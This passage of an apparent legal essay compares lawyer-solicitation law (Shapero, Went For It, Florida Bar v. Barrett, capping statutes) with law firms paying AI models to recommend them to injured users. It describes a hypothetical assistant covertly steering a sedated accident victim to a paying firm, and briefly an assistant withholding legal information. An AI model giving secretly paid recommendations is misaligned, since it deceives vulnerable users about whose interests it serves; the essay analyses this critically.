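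Primus had solicited Williams by letter rather than in person, which helped her, but her motive changed the legal test. Neither she nor the ACLU would have taken a share of any damages, and the Court regarded the ACLU's lawsuits as a form of political expression. To punish that kind of speech, South Carolina had to show more than a risk of misconduct. It had to show that Primus had actually pressured or misled Williams, and the evidence did not support such a finding.

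The lawyer's motive cannot explain the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Shapero v. Kentucky Bar Association* (1988). Shapero wanted to find paying clients by writing to people whose homes were in foreclosure. In his letter, he warned, "you may be about to lose your home", and urged them to "Call NOW, don't wait." Kentucky's bar authorities did not find the letter misleading, but they refused to approve it because it would go only to people known to need the service.

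This time the Court based its decision on the medium, a letter. It reasoned that a homeowner may be just as overwhelmed by a newspaper ad, so her state of mind cannot separate a lawful message from an unlawful one. The test is whether the way the lawyer communicates makes it easy to exploit that state of mind. A reader can put a letter in a drawer. The letter also leaves a copy, so a state can require lawyers to file their letters with an agency and can punish those who lie. Kentucky also could not object to the targeting itself, since speech does not lose its protection by being "more efficient". The Court later qualified this by letting Florida make lawyers wait 30 days before writing to accident victims.

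Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented in *Shapero*, and some of her objections apply better to an AI assistant than to a form letter. She compared unsolicited legal advice to a free sample that most people cannot evaluate, and she expected the lawyer's wish for business to bias the advice. A letter that seems personal suggests that the writer knows and cares about the reader's problem. Other lawyers will rarely see such a letter, so a lawyer who writes a bad one risks little embarrassment among colleagues.

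In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for a speaker who solicited clients live and for profit. Scott Fane, an accountant, found clients by telephoning business executives he did not know and arranging to meet them, which Florida's accountancy board prohibited. The Court struck down the prohibition as it applied to business clients, mainly because of the kind of people Fane was soliciting. They met him in their own offices at a time they chose, and usually checked his references before hiring him. If they weren't interested when he first called, they could hang up.

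*Edenfield* also limited states' use of preventive rules. A state need not prove harm in each case, but it must show that the problem is real. Florida had no studies or even anecdotes, although 21 states did not specifically restrict such approaches by accountants. O'Connor, the only dissenter, thought the majority had misunderstood why professionals can be so persuasive. She thought a lawyer's power over a client comes from expertise as well as training in argument, and that accountants have expertise too.

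### Why the 2018 rule leaves out chat rooms

The reasoning in *Ohralik* was about a lawyer soliciting in person, and the bar then had to decide which newer forms of contact were similar. The lawyer Mark Fucile, in a short history of the solicitation rule, traces it from a 1908 canon against "stirring up strife and litigation," through the 1969 code that Ohio had copied, to the first Rule 7.3 in 1983. In 2002 the ABA added "real-time electronic contact" to the kinds of solicitation it prohibited.

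The ABA replaced those words with "live person-to-person contact" in 2018. Gleason explained that the old phrase covered texts and tweets, which are closer to letters because the reader can pause before replying or not reply at all. A 2016 report behind the change, which the Colorado Judicial Branch has posted online, adds that people can ignore a chat message without feeling awkward or impolite, which is harder when a lawyer is in front of them or on the telephone.

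These are the arguments from *Shapero*, applied to text on a screen. But the same revision removed the requirement to label targeted mailings as advertising, even though the Court had suggested labels as one milder alternative to a ban. Under the 2018 text, an otherwise lawful solicitation by chat no longer needs the label.

Other states have also kept broader wording. The Supreme Court of California (2026) amended its Rule 7.3 in April 2026, effective 1 June, and the rule still covers "real-time electronic contact". Alaska's rule does too, according to a comparison of state rules on the website of AILA, the immigration lawyers' association. A comment in the Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct* recommends mail, e-mail and other means that are not "live or electronically interactive". A chatbot is plainly electronically interactive, whether or not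 it counts as live.

The Oklahoma Bar Association's marked-up 2024 version of the state's comment gives Skype and FaceTime as examples of live person-to-person contact, but those are calls between people. If Marlow had a program telephone the woman in the ward, a literal reader could say that no person had contacted her. That would be an odd result, since it would let a firm automate a call that its lawyers may not make.

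CallSphere, a software vendor, rejects that reading in a 2026 guide to AI systems that take inquiries for law firms, advising that a bot may not carry out live solicitation where a human could not. No ruling supports this one-sentence answer, but it is probably the safer assumption for a firm. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 7.1 Communications Concerning a Lawyer's Services and ER 7.3 Solicitation* says lawyers may use AI chatbots but should make clear that the chatbot is not a real person. Both deal with a law firm's own bot. With a general assistant such as ChatGPT, another company runs the software and the user starts the conversation, so it is harder to say that a lawyer has approached anyone.

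### The four reasons in a chat window

In the paid recommendation, the assistant tells the woman to call Marlow first. Marlow wants money, as Ohralik did, and the woman is in about as bad a position as Carol was. The open question is whether her conversation with the assistant is more like Ohralik's visit or Shapero's letter.

Text puts little pressure on her to answer immediately. She can leave the reply on the screen overnight, show it to her sister, or close the app without offending anyone. An operator could restore some of the pressure by ending every reply with "Shall I connect you now?", since she would face the question repeatedly rather than once, as in a letter. A voice assistant adds pressure because a spoken question leaves a silence for her to fill, and she can't look back at the advice it gave a minute earlier. Someone in traction may also find it easier to talk than to type.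 But hanging up on a program is easier than asking a lawyer to leave, so the pressure from a voice assistant probably falls somewhere between that of the letter and that of the visit.

In principle, an assistant should make comparison easier than it ever was. She can ask for ten firms near the hospital, their fees and any disciplinary history, whereas Carol could hardly have asked Ohralik for reasons to hire another lawyer. But Marlow has paid the adviser she would use for the comparison. Powell's self-directed client was better off partly because she could consult family, friends or a referral agency first, and many users now consult the assistant instead. A paid recommendation corrupts that second opinion, however long she has to think it over, while a separate ad does not if the reply really is independent of it. Voice makes this somewhat worse, because ten firms are hard to compare by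 ear and a spoken answer will tend to name one or two.

O'Connor's account of professional influence fits the assistant better than Powell's account of the trained advocate, because the assistant has just explained the release correctly and so given the woman a reason to trust what comes next. Unlike Shapero's letter, it can also respond to her doubts. If she types that she can't afford a lawyer, it can reply that Marlow charges nothing unless she wins, which is what Ohralik told Wanda Lou. Experiments would be needed to show how much paid wording sways people, and the effect may differ between text and voice, though her distress is the same in both.

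The worry about missing evidence looks weakest, since a text chat normally produces a complete transcript, which is better than Ohralik's tape. A voice assistant can provide the same record if the operator keeps one and lets her see it. But a transcript shows only what the assistant told her, not that Marlow paid or what the reply would have been without the payment. Filing the message with a state agency in advance, as the Court proposed for letters, does not work when the software writes a new reply for each user. With the operator's cooperation or a law that compels it, an agency could inspect a sample of stored conversations or question the assistant while posing as patients. Using both methods, it could see far more than any bar has seen of what goes on in hospital rooms.

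### Who started the conversation

The best argument for treating the assistant like a letter is that the woman chose when to open the app, can close it, and has a copy of what it told her. In these respects she is closer to Fane's executives than to Carol. Under *Shapero*, her injuries alone don't justify a ban.

Keeping lawyers away from her also has a drawback, because other people will get to her anyway. Powell acknowledged in a footnote that insurers' adjusters ask injured people to sign releases before they have a lawyer, that this carries many of the same dangers, and that bar rules mostly don't cover adjusters. Similarly, after Mary Etta Williams received Primus's letter, she took her sick child to the doctor who had sterilized her, met his lawyer there, and signed a release at the lawyer's request. The woman with the $8,000 offer is in the same danger, and an early suggestion that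 she see a lawyer could help her a great deal.

However, the woman in the ward did not invite a law firm into the conversation by asking about the insurer's offer. Carol's mother agreed to Ohralik's hospital visit when he proposed it, and he was still disciplined. Being able to close the app also does little to protect the woman if she sees no reason to close it. Wanda Lou was confused, but she had a lawyer in her living room telling her what his share would be. The woman in the ward sees a helpful answer, and without a disclosure she doesn't know that anyone is selling her anything.

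This second argument is strong against hidden payment, but it doesn't make a text chat a live encounter. The woman has time and a way out, which Wanda Lou lacked. The paid recommendation is wrong because it misleads her about whose advice she is getting, and it would mislead her just as much if she took a week to decide. The *Ohralik* reasons give little support for a complete ban on ordinary, separate text ads. They are more persuasive against a voice assistant that brings up Marlow unprompted and presses for an answer, and most persuasive if the software places the call, because then she has chosen neither the time nor the subject.

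The value of early legal advice also doesn't justify letting anyone buy the referral. Ohio's old rule let a lawyer give the advice but barred him from profiting from it. Likewise, the assistant's unpaid reply gives the woman the advice without any money from Marlow.

Under *Edenfield*, a US state that wanted to ban paid recommendations by assistants would need evidence of a real problem, at least where the recommendations were truthful and not misleading. That evidence is hard to collect while the ads in wide public use are separate from the answers. The First Amendment restricts only governments, so OpenAI or Google could prohibit paid recommendations to injured users without waiting for proof that any of them had been harmed.

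## Approaching people soon after a disaster: Florida's waiting period and a California chat-room opinion

The U.S. Supreme Court protected lawyers' letters in *Shapero*, but seven years later it let Florida ban them for the first 30 days after an accident. Although both cases concerned letters, the Florida case differed in their timing and in the evidence the state had gathered about that timing.

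### Thirty days without letters

The company that sued in *Florida Bar v. Went For It, Inc.* (1995) was a referral service owned by G. Stewart McHenry, a Florida lawyer. It wanted to write to accident victims within 30 days of the accident and refer them to participating lawyers. Two Florida rules prevented this. One barred lawyers from sending such letters to injured people or their relatives until 30 days had passed, or knowingly letting anyone else send them. The other barred lawyers from accepting referrals from a service that contacted people in ways forbidden to lawyers. Florida could therefore restrain a referral company by disciplining the lawyers who accepted its referrals.

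A state that restricts truthful advertising has to show that it has a substantial interest, that the restriction directly advances that interest, and that the two fit reasonably. The Florida Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, had spent two years studying how the public saw lawyer advertising. Lawyers were mailing 700,000 solicitations a year in Florida, 40% of them to accident victims or survivors. In a survey of Florida adults, 54% thought that contacting people about accidents or similar events violated their privacy. Among people who had received lawyers' letters in 1987, 45% believed that such mail was designed to exploit "gullible or unstable people", and 27% thought less of the profession and the courts as a result. The Bar also collected complaints, including one about a letter that reached a family on the day of a funeral.

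These figures are better evidence of resentment than of harm to clients. The second group had received lawyers' advertising of any kind, which may not have been about an accident or have arrived within 30 days of one. The figures also don't show that anyone hired a worse lawyer because of a letter.

Five justices thought the evidence was enough. Justice O'Connor, who had dissented in *Shapero*, wrote for the majority. She reasoned that Kentucky had defended its ban as a protection against undue pressure and had offered no proof, whereas Florida was protecting people's privacy in the days after a loss and the reputation of its lawyers. She added that throwing a letter away does not undo the upset of receiving it. She thought a television commercial or a letter to the whole town was different because its sender was not knowingly confronting a particular family with its own loss.

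The referral service objected that the ban also covered people with minor injuries, who could judge a lawyer's offer. O'Connor replied that it was hard to imagine a rule that sorted victims by the severity of their pain or grief, and that a short ban for everyone avoided the problem.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the four dissenters, thought the Bar's evidence was weak. The Bar had supplied no copies of its surveys and little information about how it had chosen the people questioned. He also thought the ban did harm, because after a serious accident someone often has to find witnesses and preserve evidence at once. Insurers' adjusters and the other side's lawyers could approach the victim immediately, but a lawyer who wanted to represent her could not even write to her until the waiting period ended.

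The majority answered that injured Floridians could still find lawyers through billboards, television and the telephone directory, and that nobody had produced a case in which the wait had hurt someone. The lack of such cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person who signed away a good claim in the second week without hearing from a lawyer may not know that she lost anything, so her case is unlikely to reach a court.

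### Waiting periods now

Florida's ban is still in force, now as part of The Florida Bar's *Rule 4-7.18*. The state's supreme court rewrote several neighbouring provisions in *In re Amendments to Rules Regulating The Florida Bar* in 2023 but did not change the 30-day period. The rule also forbids a lawyer, at any time, to write to someone if the lawyer knows or reasonably should know that her physical, emotional or mental state makes her unlikely to use reasonable judgment in hiring a lawyer. On day 31, Marlow may therefore write to most crash victims, but not to one it knows is heavily sedated.

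Other states have followed Florida, as Jack W. Kennedy recounts in *The Widespread Embrace of the Waiting Period*. Alabama's version, which AILA reproduces, is nearly identical.

Congress wrote a stricter rule for air disasters. The current text of OpenJurist's *49 U.S.C. § 1136* bars lawyers and their agents from making unsolicited contact with injured people or victims' relatives about a possible injury or death claim before the 45th day after the accident. The period was 30 days until 2000. The statute also applies to "any potential party to the litigation", which would normally include the airline, so it partly answers Kennedy's complaint. It may still not cover an insurer that is not itself a likely party.

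Families can approach a lawyer whenever they like, according to a leaflet from the law firm Motley Rice. Some have good reason not to wait. After the midair collision over the Potomac, one firm wrote to the airline, its regional carrier and two manufacturers asking them to preserve evidence, and filed the form required for a claim against the US government, according to *Clifford Law Reacts to NTSB Preliminary Report on Potomac Crash*.

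### A lawyer in the survivors' chat room

A waiting period applies equally to everyone until a set date. In 2004 an ethics committee of the State Bar of California considered a case in which the readers' condition mattered more than the date. Its nonbinding advisory opinion appears in full in Ezel's *State Bar of California COPRAC Formal Opinion 2004-166*.

In the committee's hypothetical case, a personal injury lawyer finds a chat room for victims of a recent mass disaster and their families. According to its home page, the room is for emotional support from people similarly affected. She reads the conversation for a while, then introduces herself as a lawyer and offers to answer questions, hoping that someone will hire her.

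The committee first decided that this was not prohibited solicitation. California's rule at the time defined solicitation as an offer made for money and delivered "in person or by telephone", or directed to someone who already had a lawyer. Nobody in the chat room was known to have a lawyer, and the messages were not telephone calls, even if they travelled over telephone lines. The committee conceded that live chat gives people less chance to reflect than e-mail does, and that this might be a reason to amend the rule. But it would not read the existing wording more broadly, because lawyers needed fair notice of what could get them disciplined.

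Committees elsewhere had reached the opposite conclusion. West Virginia's disciplinary board, quoted in the Jax Daily Record's *Legal Opinion*, grouped chat with phone calls and visits because it could be more immediate, intrusive and persuasive than e-mail.

The California committee still found the lawyer's conduct improper on two grounds, one of which was intrusion. The rule barred any message sent in an intrusive manner, whether or not it counted as solicitation, and people who come to a chat room for comfort do not expect to meet a lawyer looking for work. The committee added in a footnote that the same offer would not be intrusive in a room devoted to victims' legal rights. The D.C. Bar's *Ethics Opinion 316* similarly permits lawyers to chat with internet users who are looking for legal information.

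The other ground was the readers' state of mind. A California standard presumed a violation if the lawyer "knows or should reasonably know" that a potential client is in no condition to make a reasonable judgment about hiring a lawyer. The committee inferred from the room's stated purpose that people there were probably in distress, without asking how any particular visitor was coping, and it expected the lawyer to do the same.

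In *Lawyers in Chat Rooms*, Eric Goldman sympathized with the committee's aim but thought that merely offering to answer questions was fairly harmless and might even help people grieve. His objection has some force, since a stranger with legal knowledge could be very useful in that chat room. But the lawyer in the example wanted paying clients, and she could have offered her knowledge without seeking them.

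The State Bar of California's *California Ethics Opinions Table* (2026) still lists the opinion, although the state replaced the underlying rule in 2018. The first holding is now doubtful, because California's current rule covers "real-time electronic contact". The concern about state of mind remains. Lawyers arrived "in droves" after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, according to *After a natural disaster, sometimes there's a thin line between attorney help* (Persky, 2026). In guidance on the fires, reproduced in vLex's *Regulatory Information for Attorneys Impacted by the California Fires*, the State Bar reminds lawyers not to solicit people whose physical, emotional or mental state may impair their judgment about hiring one.

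### What an assistant knows, and how soon

A Florida lawyer who wants to write to the woman in the hospital bed must first find out about the crash, perhaps from a police report or a newspaper. She tells the assistant about it herself in her first message. She may also mention that she is on morphine, hasn't slept and is afraid of losing her job. Those details would give the assistant more information about her ability to choose than most lawyers had about the strangers they wrote to.

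An operator would have a poor defence in arguing that software doesn't know anything, because "should reasonably know" depends on what a reasonable person with the same information would conclude. And if the operator makes commercial use of the user's words by having its system infer from them that an injury firm is relevant, it can hardly disregard those words when someone asks whether she was fit to choose a lawyer.

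A better defence is that an injury does not prove poor judgment. Someone with a broken pelvis may be clear-headed and resent the suggestion that she isn't. The California standard created only a presumption, for a chat room where nearly everyone had come for support. A general assistant has no such stated purpose. People use it for grief, legal questions and shopping, sometimes in one conversation, so the committee's reasoning about intrusion has to be applied to each message. A law firm's ad beneath "I keep hearing the brakes" intrudes much as the lawyer did in the support room, while an ad beneath "How do I check a lawyer's disciplinary record?" is closer to the lawyer's approach in the room about legal rights.

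Marlow's own knowledge is harder to assess. It never sees the woman's chat, so under *Went For It* its ad seems to belong with the television commercial. But Marlow wrote the context hint that helps select her. If the hint reads "people in hospital after a crash", Marlow knows what kind of person will see the ad, though not their names. The California committee held its lawyer responsible for that kind of knowledge about a group of readers rather than an individual. On that reasoning, a firm that targets recent injuries should be answerable for the condition of the people it reaches, while one that targets general questions about injury law has a much better excuse. Bar authorities would have to extend the 2004 reasoning to reach that result, because the lawyer in that case posted her message in the chat room herself.

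Some of Florida's other reasons apply better than others to ads in AI answers. An operator has no profession's reputation to protect, and the woman started the conversation, whereas Florida's letters arrived uninvited. She might mind an ad less because of that, or more because she thought she was confiding in something that had nothing to sell. A state that wanted a waiting period for such ads would need to ask people like her. *Went For It* suggests that a reasonable survey and a file of complaints could be enough, though the case was decided by one vote.

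### Delay, distress or subject

An operator or a state could keep injury lawyers' ads away from people when they are vulnerable in at least three ways. It could impose a fixed delay after the accident, as Florida does. It could bar the ads from conversations in which software detects distress, which is close to OpenAI's present approach. Or it could bar them from all conversations about injury or death. The table applies each remedy to five invented users, assuming a 30-day delay and no exception for people who ask for a lawyer.

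| User | Fixed delay | Distress exclusion | Subject exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in hospital, day 1, with a broken pelvis and a release to sign by Friday | No ad | No ad, if the software recognizes her state | No ad |
| Man at home, day 2, who calmly mentions the date and a sore neck | No ad | Ad | No ad |
| Widower, day 10, who asks only how wrongful-death claims work | Ad, because he gives no date | Ad | No ad |
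| Mother, day 45, who gives the date and can't sleep or think straight | Ad | No ad | No ad |
| Woman, day 85 of a 90-day limit for filing a claim, who gives the date and is panicking | Ad | Probably no ad | No ad |

A waiting period protects everyone who was hurt recently, including people who hide their distress, without anyone having to guess how they feel. It does not protect the mother on day 45. It also depends on the date of the accident, which a lawyer can get from an accident report but an assistant has only if the user provides it.

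The wait hurts people whose deadlines arrive before it ends. New York shortens its own waiting period to 15 days if the claimant must file something within the first 30 days, according to the law firm Kreindler's *Solicitation in Aviation Cases*. That exception would not help the woman with the release, because the insurer set her deadline and it falls this week.

A distress exclusion follows the reason for the rule most closely. It can protect someone on day 45 or day 400, while leaving ads in place for people who are coping. But it depends on how people write, so it misses the widower because he is reserved, and it may miss others because they are writing in a second language. It also requires the operator to judge users' emotional states, which some users would find more intrusive than the ad. And because a close deadline is frightening, the software would tend to remove lawyers' ads for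 the people with the least time left to find a lawyer.

A subject exclusion covers all five and is easier for software to apply than a distress exclusion. But it is broad and, unlike a delay, permanent. It also removes the ads for someone who calmly asks about a two-year-old injury, and for anyone who would have learned from one that lawyers take such cases without payment in advance.

How much any of this harms a person with a deadline depends mostly on the assistant's unpaid answer. The Florida majority relied on billboards and directories to inform people during the 30 days. An assistant can do better by telling the woman on day 85 that she may have five days left, explaining what she has to file, and giving her the number of the state bar's referral line. None of the three remedies requires it to withhold that information. If an operator made its assistant avoid the subject of lawyers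 as well as the ads, that would harm her far more than Marlow's box could. *Attorney general issues guidance for lawyers after Los Angeles wildfires*, in Legal Newsline, reports that the State Bar told fire victims they had ample time to choose a lawyer. That advice is sound for a claim likely to last months or years, but it is dangerous for someone about to sign a release.

An exception for people who ask for a lawyer would remove much of the remaining drawback. Florida's written-communication requirements already exempt messages sent at a prospective client's request, and the federal rule covers only unsolicited contact. The request would have to come from the user. A user who types "ok" when the assistant asks "Would you like to see some injury lawyers?" has only agreed to an approach that the operator started.

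With that exception, a subject exclusion looks like the best of the three for recent injuries and deaths. It doesn't depend on a date or a diagnosis, and people who want a lawyer can still see the ads. The hardest case is someone who asks for a lawyer while plainly unable to weigh the choice. The operator could show that person the bar's referral line and an unpaid list of lawyers instead of the ads.

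The exclusion should also cover the other side. If an operator turned away Marlow but sold the same space to a company offering quick cash settlements, it would recreate the imbalance that Kennedy described, and the woman with the $8,000 offer would hear only from people who wanted her to sign.

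## The hidden paid recruiter: Florida Bar v. Barrett

A family that gets a lawyer's letter soon after a crash at least knows that a lawyer sent it. In 1994, Molly Glass's family met a law firm's recruiter in a Florida hospital and took him for a chaplain. The Supreme Court of Florida disbarred the lawyer who had paid him in *The Florida Bar v. Barrett* (2005).

### The chaplain's card

David Barrett was the managing partner of a law firm in Tallahassee. Around January 1993 he hired Chad Cooper, an ordained minister, as a "paralegal". Cooper's main job was to find clients, and he testified that his instructions were to "do whatever you need to do" to get them. His salary averaged $20,000 a year, and his yearly bonuses were generally larger. Cooper said Barrett also offered him $100,000 for a large case.

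Barrett paid for Cooper, a paralegal, to take the chaplain's course at Tallahassee Memorial Hospital so that he would have a reason to be in its emergency areas. In March 1994 a car struck Glass's son as he rode his bicycle, and Cooper met the family while the son was in intensive care. Cooper was dressed like a pastor, introduced himself as a chaplain and offered to pray with them. He then gave one of Glass's relatives the business card of Eric Hoffman, Barrett's partner, and suggested that the family call.

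While Glass sat at her son's bedside, someone she might have sued offered her $10,000 to sign a release. The offer infuriated her, and she wanted a lawyer she could trust. After her son died, she hired the firm the chaplain had recommended. The firm negotiated a settlement, and she was pleased with it until May 1999, when she read a newspaper article about improper solicitation and realized what Cooper had been doing at the hospital.

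In April 1994 Cooper also referred a friend, Terry Charleston, to the firm after a car accident left Charleston quadriplegic. The case settled for more than $3 million, and Cooper's bonus that year was $47,500. Barrett testified that the bonus was for pastoral care and companionship. The referee, who hears the evidence in Florida disciplinary cases, found that Barrett was lying and that the bonus was payment for the case. Because Cooper already knew Charleston, the only charge over this referral was fee splitting.

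Barrett sent Cooper to Miami and Chicago to look for clients after the ValuJet crash of May 1996, without success. He denied knowing about the trips, but his firm's records showed $974.24 for Cooper's travel. In September 1997 he fired Cooper because, as Hoffman told a legal assistant, "it was getting pretty hot". Cooper then solicited patients for a chiropractor, and the law firm paid him $200 for each one who became its client. Barrett signed the cheques for eight of them, after asking whether there was insurance coverage.

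### From suspension to disbarment

The referee found 22 improper solicitations, including Glass's, as well as fee splitting and deceit. He recommended a one-year suspension, giving Barrett credit for his clean record, character witnesses, cooperation and remorse. Barrett asked for 20 days, which two other lawyers had received for improper solicitation. The Florida Bar asked for disbarment, and all seven justices agreed.

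The court objected most to the disguise. Barrett had sent a paid recruiter to families "in their most needy time" under the pretence of offering spiritual comfort. He had also run organized schemes for years, and he knew they were wrong, since he fired Cooper for fear of getting caught. He then lied to the referee. The court wanted a penalty that would deter other lawyers and considered the mitigating facts trivial by comparison.

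The justices relied on *Florida Bar v. Weinstein* (1993), in which a lawyer lied to hospital staff to get into a critically injured patient's room, solicited him there, and gave false or misleading testimony about it. The court disbarred Weinstein too. Other Florida lawyers had received lighter penalties for soliciting clients unethically: a public reprimand for Gaer in 1980, eighteen months' suspension for Sawyer in 1982, six months for Stafford in 1989 and a year for Wolfe in 2000. Barrett and Weinstein seem to have received the harsher penalty because they lied, both to reach clients and later under oath.

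During the hearing, the Bar dropped its allegation that Cooper had solicited a woman named Frances Brown. He testified that he gave her only the number of the church where he was pastor, and the Bar's lawyer believed him. A minister may give a troubled person a telephone number, but it matters whose number it is and whether anyone is paying him to pass it on.

### When a lawyer answers for someone else

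The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 501 describes a harmless case that looks a little like Cooper's. A lawyer asks a banker friend to give the lawyer's name to any customer who might need an estate plan. The ABA's committee saw no solicitation, because the lawyer has no authority over the banker, does not control what he says, and cannot make him say anything. The lawyer also has no particular customer in mind. Satisfied clients may likewise recommend a lawyer to their friends, even at the lawyer's request.

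A stricter rule would cut people off from a common source of help. In a 2019 survey that the committee cites, 32% of consumers had asked friends or family to suggest a lawyer, and 16% had asked another lawyer.

The committee's reasoning about the banker mostly concerns control, but payment matters separately. If the lawyer paid the banker $200 for each client, Rule 7.2(b)'s ban on paying for recommendations would apply even if the lawyer never told him what to say. The money would also give the lawyer some of the missing control, because the banker would have a reason to mention the lawyer more often without being told to.

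A law firm has more responsibility for people who work for it. Under Rule 5.3, a supervising lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that nonlawyers the firm employs or retains act in line with the lawyer's own duties, and the committee expects this to include training them on solicitation. The supervisor is responsible for a violation if the supervisor ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. Barrett would have failed any version of this test, since he devised the hospital plan and paid for the results.

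The committee applied the supervision rule to a hired lead generator as well as to the firm's own staff. So if Marlow Injury Law hired an assistant's operator to recommend it, Marlow would need to find out what the assistant was telling injured people rather than wait to hear about it from new clients.

### Laws that reach the recruiter

The Supreme Court of Florida could take away Barrett's licence, but Cooper didn't have one. Capping statutes also apply to recruiters who are not lawyers. California's *Business and Professions Code section 6151* defines a runner or capper as any "person, firm, association or corporation" acting "for consideration", meaning in return for something of value, as a lawyer's agent in getting business. Acting as a capper is unlawful, and so is soliciting someone else to become one, so both the recruiter and the lawyer who hires him can be guilty.

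A first conviction carries up to a year in jail, a fine of up to $15,000, or both. A repeat offender can get up to four years. Under *Business and Professions Code section 6154*, a contract that a lawyer secures through a capper is void. If the lawyer loses a suit under the state's unfair-practices laws, the court must also take away any fees the lawyer got from that contract. In California, Glass's contract with Barrett's firm would have been void no matter how well the firm had handled her case.

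In Texas, where the offence is called barratry, it is a crime both to pay someone to solicit clients and to accept the payment. A client obtained this way can sue to void the contract with the lawyer, recover the fees and collect a $10,000 penalty.

California has recently made capping much riskier. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 37* (2025), known as SB 37, lets anyone sue over capping, even if the authorities don't act. The court can award between $5,000 and $100,000 for each violation, or three times the actual damages if that is more. The California Senate Judiciary Committee wrote in its analysis that the State Bar, which generally enforces these rules, was short of money and that private suits would supplement its work.

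A further law, AB 2039, followed in September 2026, with no votes against it in the final roll calls listed in LegiScan's *CA AB2039* (2026). It adds a civil penalty of $25,000 per violation, according to the official summary on CalMatters' *AB 2039* (2026). It also requires the State Bar to set up summary disbarment, which is faster than the ordinary procedure, for lawyers convicted of capping as a felony, or as a misdemeanour if they acted knowingly and for financial gain.

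The disbarment provision probably matters more than the penalty. In *California Capping Law Could Cost Attorneys Their Licenses* (Song, 2026), lawyers familiar with the trade estimate that brokers get about 10% of the lawyer's fee, so a lawyer keeps $18,000 of a $20,000 fee. If a $25,000 penalty were the only punishment, capping would still be profitable on average unless the authorities caught at least 72% of cases, and they surely catch far fewer. One lawyer told Song that discovery is "virtually impossible" unless someone involved reports the deal. AB 2039 therefore also forbids employers and law firms from retaliating against people who report such violations in good faith.

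Song's interviews also show how brokers win trust. A broker at the scene of an accident may promise to testify that the victim was not at fault, so the victim takes him for a helpful witness when he then suggests a lawyer.

### The Los Angeles allegations

The best-known recent allegations of capping concern Los Angeles County's $4 billion settlement of about 11,000 claims of sexual abuse in its juvenile halls and foster homes. For the Los Angeles Times' *In the biggest sex abuse settlement in U.S. history* (2025), a reporter spent two weeks outside a county benefits office and spoke with seven people who said vendors there had paid them to sue. Most said they had been abused in juvenile hall but had not planned to sue. Two said the vendors told them to invent a claim. The reported payments ranged from about $20 to $200.

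Downtown LA Law Group had filed all seven plaintiffs' lawsuits. It represents more than 2,700 people in the settlement, and its retainer agreements give it 45% of what each client receives. By the time the Los Angeles Times published *L.A. County to pay out an additional $828 million* (2025), nine plaintiffs had said recruiters paid them, and four of the nine had said they were told to make up claims.

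The firm denies paying anyone to sue or ever authorizing a representative to do so. It says it screens every claim for truthfulness and would immediately cut ties with any associate who paid clients. The newspaper could not reach the vendors, so there is little public evidence about who employed them. A man who sold phones beside them said the vendors told him they earned money for each person they signed up, but he also admitted taking $50 and making up a claim.

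In November 2025 the county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, confirmed that the firm was one of several under investigation, according to the Daily Journal's *LA DA investigating several firms for possible false sex abuse claims* (2025). A January 2026 court filing revealed that the State Bar was also investigating the firm, according to the ABA Journal's *California bar investigating law firm over alleged fake sex abuse claims*. Neither investigation is a finding of guilt.

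Hochman later asked a judge to delay the payouts until 31 December 2026, saying as many as 81% of the claims might be fraudulent. Lawyers for the claimants replied that he was not a party to the settlement and was publicly branding survivors, many of them gravely ill, as possible fraudsters. The judge refused his request in June, according to MyNewsLA's *Judge Denies DA Hochman's Request to Stay Abuse Payouts* (2026). The decision did not determine how many claims are false.

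Even if every allegation is true, it is unlikely that anyone took the vendors for disinterested advisers, because they offered cash on a pavement full of people selling things. The victims of any invented claims would be the county and the real survivors who share the money. Cooper, by contrast, deceived the clients themselves, who had genuine injuries. A capping statute covers both kinds of conduct, but a paid recommendation by an AI assistant is much closer to Cooper's.

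### Whether disclosure would have helped Glass

Cooper broke several rules at once, so it helps to change the facts. If he had been an ordinary chaplain who recommended Hoffman because Hoffman had once done good work for his cousin, he would have been in the banker's position, and Glass would have had his honest opinion, whatever its value. If he had come to the ward in a suit and said that he worked for Barrett, that would still have been improper solicitation, as Ohralik's visits were, but Glass would have known whose interests he served. What Cooper did was worse than either, because his role gave Glass good reason to think he wanted nothing from her, and Barrett was paying him to take advantage of that.

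Payment alone does not make a helper untrustworthy. Hospitals pay their nurses, and many also pay their chaplains. But Cooper's bonuses, unlike a nurse's wages, depended on which lawyer a patient called.

Barrett's firm got Glass's case because it paid Cooper, which was no evidence of how well the firm handled wrongful-death claims. As far as the chaplain's advice went, her good result was luck. One could argue in Barrett's defence that Glass lost nothing, since she did not sign the release, found a lawyer and was happy with the settlement. But after years of being satisfied with the outcome, she still felt wronged when she found out how the firm had got her case.

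Suppose Cooper had told Glass, "This firm pays me for the clients I bring in." She was already furious that someone had tried to profit from her son's injuries, and she would probably have thrown the card away. Disclosure would have ended the deception, largely by making the scheme useless. Barrett paid for the chaplaincy course because families trust chaplains, and few would have trusted one who said he was on commission.

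Disclosure would not have fixed everything. Florida's rules prohibited the visit and the payments whether or not Glass knew about them, and even open recruiting would affect other families. A hospital lets chaplains into intensive care because they have nothing to sell. If some openly worked for law firms, every family there would have to wonder whether the next person who offered to pray with them did too.

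Utah has relied more on disclosure. The Utah State Bar's *Ethics Opinion 22-02* quotes a comment under which law firms could pay for client referrals if the arrangement was reasonable, had the required authorization, and was disclosed to the client in writing before she hired the firm. Such a notice would have given Glass a chance to back out. But she would have received it at the lawyer's office, after acting on the chaplain's advice, and she might have signed it along with the other paperwork.

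### An assistant as the trusted helper

The woman with the $8,000 offer is in much the same position as Glass was: each has a release from the other side and turns to a helper who seems to have no stake in the matter. The assistant's sound advice about the release gives her a better reason to trust it than Cooper's clothing gave Glass. If the assistant then says "Call Marlow Injury Law first" and Marlow has secretly paid for that recommendation, the operator is doing for Marlow what Cooper did for Barrett. A separate ad is more like a poster in the hospital corridor, which she may find distasteful but can recognize as the firm's own.

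A user who assumes that all of a chatbot's answers are for sale will not feel betrayed to learn that one was. An operator could therefore argue, with some force, that a chatbot differs from a member of the clergy because everyone knows that a company runs it to make money. But OpenAI tells users that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and a user who believes this has a specific reason to treat a recommendation as unpaid. An operator that made the same promise and then sold recommendations would be lying more directly than Cooper, who, as far as the court's opinion shows, never told Glass that nobody was paying him.

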